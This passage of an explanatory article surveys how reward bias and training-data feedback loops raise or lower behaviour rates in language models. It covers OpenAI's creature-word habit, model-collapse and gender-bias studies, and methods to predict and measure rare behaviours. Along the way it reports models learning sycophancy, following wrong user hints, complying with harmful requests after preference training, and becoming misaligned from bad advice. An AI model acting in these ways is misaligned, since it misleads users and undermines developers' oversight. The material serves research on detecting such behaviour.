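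The increases, their concentration in Nerdy and the reward's bias toward the words were all measured. The spread from Nerdy to other answers is inferred, but the parallel growth supports it well. The evidence that SFT reinforced the habit is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say how many SFT examples contained the words or whether models had written them, and it doesn't report testing a model trained without those examples. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which is consistent with the feedback loop. But its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have directly increased its use of the words.

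OpenAI also gives no absolute rates in its text. A rise of 175% could take a word from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000, or from 10% to 27.5%. Without those rates, and the rate in the training data, outsiders can't calculate how much the models amplified the habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, an informal test on the forum LessWrong, found no mention of goblins in ten GPT-5.5 answers and took this as evidence against blaming RLHF. Ten answers are far too few to support that, because a model that mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers would still produce ten without any about 90% of the time.

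OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction was never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

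Adding an instruction to one product does not change the model, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction. Retiring Nerdy changed the prompts that the model received, but not how it would respond to a given prompt. Only the changes to the reward and the data address the cause that OpenAI identified, and OpenAI does not report in its account how often the behaviour occurs in a model trained after those changes.

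### When the rate settles and when it runs away

A simple calculation shows how far such a loop can push a habit. Let p be the habit's rate in the current model, and suppose that each round has three steps:

1. The model writes answers, and a reward or filter selects among them, which multiplies the habit's odds by k.
2. Developers mix the selected answers with fresh human text. The human text makes up a share h of the new dataset and shows the habit at a rate q.
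3. They train the next model on this mixture, and it copies the habit's rate exactly.

The next model's rate is then

p′ = h × q + (1 − h) × kp / (1 − p + kp)

Suppose the human text and the first model both have a rate of 2%, k is 1.5, and human text makes up a fifth of each new dataset. In the first round, selection raises the rate from 2% to 2.97%, and mixing in the human text lowers it to 2.78%. The rate reaches 17% after ten rounds and eventually settles at 42%. With no human text, the odds grow by half each round, so the rate reaches 54% after ten rounds and continues to rise towards 100%.

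The table shows where the rate ends up for other values, again with a rate of 2% in the human text.

| Human share of each new dataset | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 28% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 42% | 71% |
| 10% | 10% | 71% | 85% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

While the habit is rare, each round multiplies the model-written part of its rate by about (1 − h)k. If that number is comfortably below 1, the rate settles at roughly

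q × h / [1 − (1 − h)k]

which is a fixed multiple of the human rate. If it is above 1, the habit grows until it is so common that selection has little left to add. The final rate then depends mostly on k and h. With k at 1.5 and a fifth of the data human, a habit found in one human answer in a million would still end up at 40%, though it would take longer to get there.

To prevent runaway amplification, the human share of the data, h, must exceed 1 − 1/k. This threshold is a third at k = 1.5 and two-thirds at k = 3. In the earlier example of preference training, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2 multiplied the odds by 148. If that happened every round, more than 99% of the data would have to be human text.

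Real loops are less regular, because k can change from round to round and models don't copy their data exactly. A filter can push k below 1. If developers remove every model-written answer that shows the habit, k is 0 and the next model's rate falls to h × q, which is lower than the human rate. But if they keep the reward that favoured the habit, the next stage of RL will start raising the rate again.

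### Sampling and stability

A feedback loop can also change how common a behaviour is when nobody selects the outputs, because the model may produce that behaviour more or less often than it appears in the training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a dataset that gains a batch of new examples each round. People label some of the batch and the latest model labels the rest, as might happen if users posted photographs online with automatic tags. A new model then trains on everything collected so far.

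Let δ be the largest difference that one round of training can create between a rate in the data and the same rate in the model's outputs. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's total departure from the original human rate is, on average, at most

δ / h

where h is the human-labelled share of each new batch. Each new batch passes on only the share 1 − h of the model's error, and training then adds at most δ. The two effects balance when the error is δ/h. If 20% of each batch is human, for example, the loop can multiply the one-round error by no more than five. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger.

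If the model samples from accurate probabilities, δ is small, but if it always gives its most probable answer, δ can be large. Each round of feedback can then exaggerate the majority further.

Taori and Hashimoto first tested this with small computer-generated pictures, half of which showed dogs. When the model labelled 80% of each batch, the share of pictures it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. When it labelled 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points. This classifier also had to pick one label per picture, but Taori and Hashimoto expected it to behave like a sampler, as Nakkiran and Bansal had found for networks that fit their training labels exactly. The classifier's accuracy improved as the dataset grew, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the small rise in bias.

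The loop was less stable on imSitu, the collection of labelled activities in which earlier researchers had found gender amplification. In the activities that Taori and Hashimoto selected, women made up about 70% of the people in the data but 90% of those in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the predicted share was 97% when the model labelled 80% of each batch and 95% when it labelled half. Most of the increase therefore came before any feedback. Predictions for mostly male activities became more male at the same time, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

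They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of each new batch, and compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens, while beam search looks for the most probable text overall. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the predicted limit, which Taori and Hashimoto had calculated from the first model's error rather than the largest possible error.

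Outputs can be stable without matching the data. An automatic classifier labelled about 23% of the original completions as toxic, but only 14.5% of those generated with nucleus sampling, both at the start and at the end of the loop. Beam search reduced the figure to 11.5%, although the same loop made quotation marks more common.

Training GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its examples, made beam search more stable. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-token sequences came directly from its training data.

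### Gender gaps in synthetic biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether a loop also strengthens a language model's gender stereotypes. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, a model wrote new biographies and the next model trained on them.

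The model generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so on average about half of the text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. The experiment also compared training the same model further in every round with going back to the same starting model each time.

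To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the person's profession and a related one (for example, nurse or physician). For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. The gap in the table is the square root of the average squared difference, in percentage points. It was 13.2 before the model was trained on any synthetic text.

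| Training | Largest gap in later rounds | Gap after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, seeded text | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, few-shot text | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Restarted each round, seeded text | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted each round, few-shot text | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The gap grew under all four synthetic methods but not when the model kept training on the human biographies, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the growth. Some of the changes follow stereotypes. The model's recognition rate was initially 9 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses, and the difference reached 43 points after five rounds of continued training on seeded text.

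Other changes look more like noise. For people who worked as models, accuracy was 21 points higher for women after the fourth round of the same run, but 24 points higher for men after the fifth. The gap also measures only the difference in accuracy between groups, so it doesn't show how often a model will produce a stereotype in its own writing.

Proskurina and colleagues define "fairness collapse" as bias that grows before the usual signs of a deteriorating model appear. Their best evidence comes from the first round of continued training on seeded text, when the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed close to 42%.

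The later rounds support the claim less well. By the fourth, the MMLU score had fallen to 34%, but it also fell to 35% when the model was instead trained on human biographies for the same number of further rounds. The decline therefore seems to come mostly from repeated training on a small, narrow collection. Proskurina and colleagues also point out that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's training data, which the previous model had partly or wholly written. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models still predicted human text well.

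With few-shot text and continued training, the gap almost returned to its starting value. By then the model scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so the smaller gap is hardly a sign of recovery.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the biography experiments, each round's synthetic text replaced the previous round's, while Taori and Hashimoto kept all earlier data. This difference matters a lot even when a model is unbiased, because each round's outputs are only a limited sample.

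Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out results from earlier work for a very simple model, a bell curve. In each round, the model draws n values from its current curve, and a new curve is fitted to the data. If the new values replace the old ones, the curve's variance (a measure of its spread) shrinks towards zero and its centre wanders. If they join all the earlier values, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

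sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100 this is 98.4%, however many rounds follow.

The same is true of the earlier example of a model with two equally good answers. When the model was retrained for 100 rounds on only its latest 100 answers, the average chance that two samples differ fell from 50% to about 18%. If each batch of 100 is instead added to the earlier ones, that chance falls only to 49.7%. The original answers stay in the dataset, and the hundredth new batch makes up 1% of the total, so a random imbalance in that batch barely changes the overall balance.

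Keeping old data gives less protection against selection that always pushes in the same direction. With k at 1.5 and no fresh human text, the habit that starts at 2% reaches 54% after ten rounds if each batch replaces the last, but only 5% if batches of equal size accumulate on top of the original human one. Even then, its share keeps growing and would pass half after several thousand rounds.

Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for the variety of a model's outputs. If a selector keeps only the samples closest to some target, the variance falls to zero. This happens even if all the old data are kept, but slowly, roughly as a power of the number of rounds. The proof assumes bell curves that start near the target.

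They are mainly concerned with organisations that can check synthetic data only against a small, unrepresentative collection, such as one hospital's records. To imitate this, they divided real images unevenly among ten holders. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced four times as many images as needed, and a selection rule chose a quarter of them to add to the training pool. They measured variety by recall, the extent to which generated images cover the range of real ones.

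On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, choosing the images closest to the average of the reference images gave a recall of 0.35, compared with 0.48 for choosing at random. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the same rule gave 0.46, compared with 0.28 for random choice, so selecting images by their closeness to a skewed reference doesn't always reduce variety. Scoring the images against references from all ten holders raised recall to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on the faces.

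## Predicting a behaviour's rate before and after training

Counting how often a behaviour appears in a new dataset is a poor way to predict how often the trained model will show it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) added mentions of goblins to the answers for 5% of the prompts in an SFT dataset. For 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset, the preferred answer mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. After training on both datasets, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of test tasks. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts.

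The rates differ so much partly because the tests and the data differed in ways that a count of 5% doesn't capture. The goblin test counted the same habit that the data contained, and every goblin answer in the preference data had been preferred over another answer. The marriage question tested whether bad advice spreads to another subject.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

For preference data, comparing how often a behaviour appears in preferred and rejected answers is more useful than counting its total appearances. The comparison estimates the direction of the reward gap, much as OpenAI's audit of creature words did.

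Bhalla and colleagues made this comparison without choosing the behaviours in advance. They took the model's features from a sparse autoencoder and grouped those that tend to be active together. For each group they calculated

signal = share of preferred answers with the feature active − share of rejected answers with it active

averaged over the features in the group. They then trained the model with DPO on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 answer pairs, and measured how the features' activity in its answers changed. Across the whole dataset, the signal explained 90% of the variation in these changes. A version that made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, which Bhalla and colleagues think is often too little to change the model noticeably.

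The test prompts came from Dolci too, so the 90% figure may not hold for prompts unlike those in the training data. The figure also describes changes in feature activity, which don't translate directly into the share of answers that show a behaviour. A good overall prediction can also miss a change limited to certain kinds of prompt. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's summary of this work, reports that sycophancy stayed about level overall but rose in answers to nonsensical physics questions.

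In RL there are no fixed answer pairs to compare. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, 2026) show that each training step multiplies an answer's probability by some factor, and that a trait's average level changes by the covariance between that factor and the trait. Their estimates closely tracked the changes in a half-billion-parameter model that was rewarded only for correct arithmetic but learned to follow users' hints. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The calculation needs the model from after each step, so it can explain a change but can't predict it.

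### Projecting data onto a trait

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to score training data for a named trait, such as sycophancy, using the model's own activations. These are the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The method treats a trait as a direction among them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a similar procedure:

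1. Write five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite, and combine each with 30 questions.
2. Record the model's activations at one layer for the 150 combinations on each side.
3. Subtract one side's average from the other's and scale the result to length 1. This gives the trait direction d.

The projection of a training example with activations a is then the dot product a · d. If each list has two numbers and d = (0.6, 0.8), an example with a = (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, and one with a = (1, −1) has a projection of −0.2. Training on a dataset with a high average projection should push the model towards the trait.

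*Persona Vectors* found strong correlations between these projections and how behaviour changed after fine-tuning, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). A strong correlation means that the projections rank datasets in roughly the right order. It doesn't give the behaviour's rate, because the ranking would be the same whether two datasets led to rates of 2% and 4% or 2% and 60%. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports higher accuracy from combining such directions with gradients, which estimate how training on an example would change the model.

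The method also works only if someone has named the trait in advance and the model can already express it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 stages of OLMo 3's pretraining. The researchers could not build a vector when the model's outputs were incoherent or did not show the trait.

Xiao and Aranguri start from an observed change in behaviour, so they don't need to name a trait first. OLMo 2 refused harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied about 7% of the time if the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They ranked the 378,341 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched this change, as measured in the model's activations. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, and retraining with those pairs' preferred and rejected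 labels swapped cut it by 78%. This is good evidence that the pairs caused much of the behaviour, but the method needs a trained model that already shows the behaviour.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict actual rates and compared their method with a keyword count. They averaged a model's activations over a dataset, then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations as it answered test questions. The datasets contained hidden preferences for an animal, a place or a politician, and the researchers had filtered out anything that seemed related to the favourite. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

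| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Keyword forecast | Activation forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 0% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 0% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 0% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, the one for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, so the close matches may partly reflect that choice. The keyword count could not have worked here because the filtering had removed the keywords.

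### Reading the data or testing other models

A language model can also read a dataset and forecast the effects of training on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning would make a failure such as deception clearly more common. A forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a case where the failure rose than to a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

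Leading models that only read sample data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A two-step system scored 0.80. A language model first rated how consistently and broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. A small statistical model then combined those ratings with how often the failure had emerged in other training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

The system does moderately better than always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which the failure rose. Its average squared error was 0.13, compared with about 0.17 for the constant forecast. The system forecasts only whether the failure will rise. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions after SFT on 1,000 examples.

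In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 24 traits, one at a time, using 50 examples of each, and measured the size of the side effects on all the other traits. For instance, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the measured side effects, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

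| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| RL towards the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |

In Hunter and colleagues' study, training another model on the data gave the best predictions. But in Chen and colleagues' study, forecasters who saw results from weaker models predicted less accurately than a system that read the data. The studies used different models and outcomes, so they don't show which approach is better. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the disagreement between models may be due to chance.

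### Pilot runs at several data shares

The most direct test is to train several copies of the intended model on data mixtures in which the behaviour makes up, for example, 0%, 1%, 5% and 25% of the data, and measure each copy's rate. Testing only one share isn't enough, because the rate seldom grows in proportion to the share. A pilot that stopped at 5% bad health advice would have missed the misalignment that GPT-4o showed at 25%. Developers can therefore estimate rates between the tested shares more safely than beyond them.

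The copy at 0% matters because fine-tuning changes rates even when the data contain no relevant signal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports irregular shifts in how often models named particular animals after training on data with no intended preference. The rates fluctuated most for the animals that the models had named most often before training. In the New York forecast, ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the city's rate from 75.8% to 0.8%. Training on the data favouring New York gave a rate of 3.4%, which is far below the starting rate but slightly above that control.

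Results also vary with the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) studied 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, after training on the same data with the same settings. Some of the difference came from sampling, since the models answered at temperature 0.7 and repeated tests of a single checkpoint also gave varying scores.

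If the standard deviation between runs is 4 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. In a pilot with one run per share, chance could therefore easily look like an effect of the data. With five runs at each share, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 2.5 points.

Running more seeds doesn't show what will happen in a larger model. Larger models learned invented biographies when these made up a smaller share of the data, but SFT also removed more of a preference planted during their pretraining, so size can change the result in either direction. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples with the strongest estimated effect on misalignment differed between models. A pilot on one model therefore can't reliably identify which examples to remove for another.

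### Measuring a low rate

If a model shows a behaviour at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 answers, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. So if 300 answers contain no cases, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 0.9%, a million answers would contain about 9,000 cases. For other sample sizes the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a case.

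Seeing a behaviour a few times gives only a rough estimate of its rate. If it appears in 3 of 300 answers, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly 23,500 answers from each model.

These figures assume independent answers to prompts drawn from the intended use. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts also gives 300 answers, but if only 1% of prompts trigger the behaviour, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten will. Detector errors also affect the measured rate. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of clean answers, a model with a true rate of 0.1% will have a measured rate of about 0.6%, so people need to check the flagged answers.

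### Exaggerating the difference between two models

Goodfire's method makes rare effects of training easier to find by exaggerating them. At each token, it takes the scores (logits) that the models from before and after training give to every possible next token, and calculates

exaggerated score = after + α × (after − before)

This multiplies each token's new probability by (new/old)^α and then rescales the results. If training doubles a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.02%, setting α to 5 multiplies the 0.02% by 32, to about 0.64%. The system picks a token using these exaggerated probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

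For the model trained on 5% bad medical advice, an α of 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers to the marriage question from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. The method also gave an early warning during RL. After 5% of a training run, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model refused a particular harmful request all 50,000 times, but the exaggerated version complied about once in 25 attempts. The fully trained model complied once in 100.

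The exaggerated rate was more than 300 times the true rate in the medical case and four times the eventual rate in the OLMo case, so no single correction would recover the real rate in both. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. The judge that labels the answers can also be wrong. For example, it marked as harmful an answer that advised building a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

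### Forecasting failures at larger scale

A model that passes a test of 1,000 prompts may still fail when it receives millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure. They measure the probability p that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if p is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a single answer. Then they look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts, n, increases. Under their model, the p exceeded by one prompt in n satisfies

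log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line to larger n.

The formula implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 0.0006%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 0.012%. In natural logarithms, −log p falls by a quarter, from about 12 to 9. Two more tenfold increases in n would reduce it to about 5.1, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time.

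Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that accurate, and 34% of all forecasts for that prompt were too low.

Low probabilities can also add up. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one case is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well, but most of their tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. The same instructions worded differently would not count, so the true risk could be higher.

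The method forecasts how an existing model will behave on more prompts, but can't predict how further training will change that behaviour. Its forecast also depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest in the test. Most importantly, the method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not be true if people change their requests after seeing what the model refuses.
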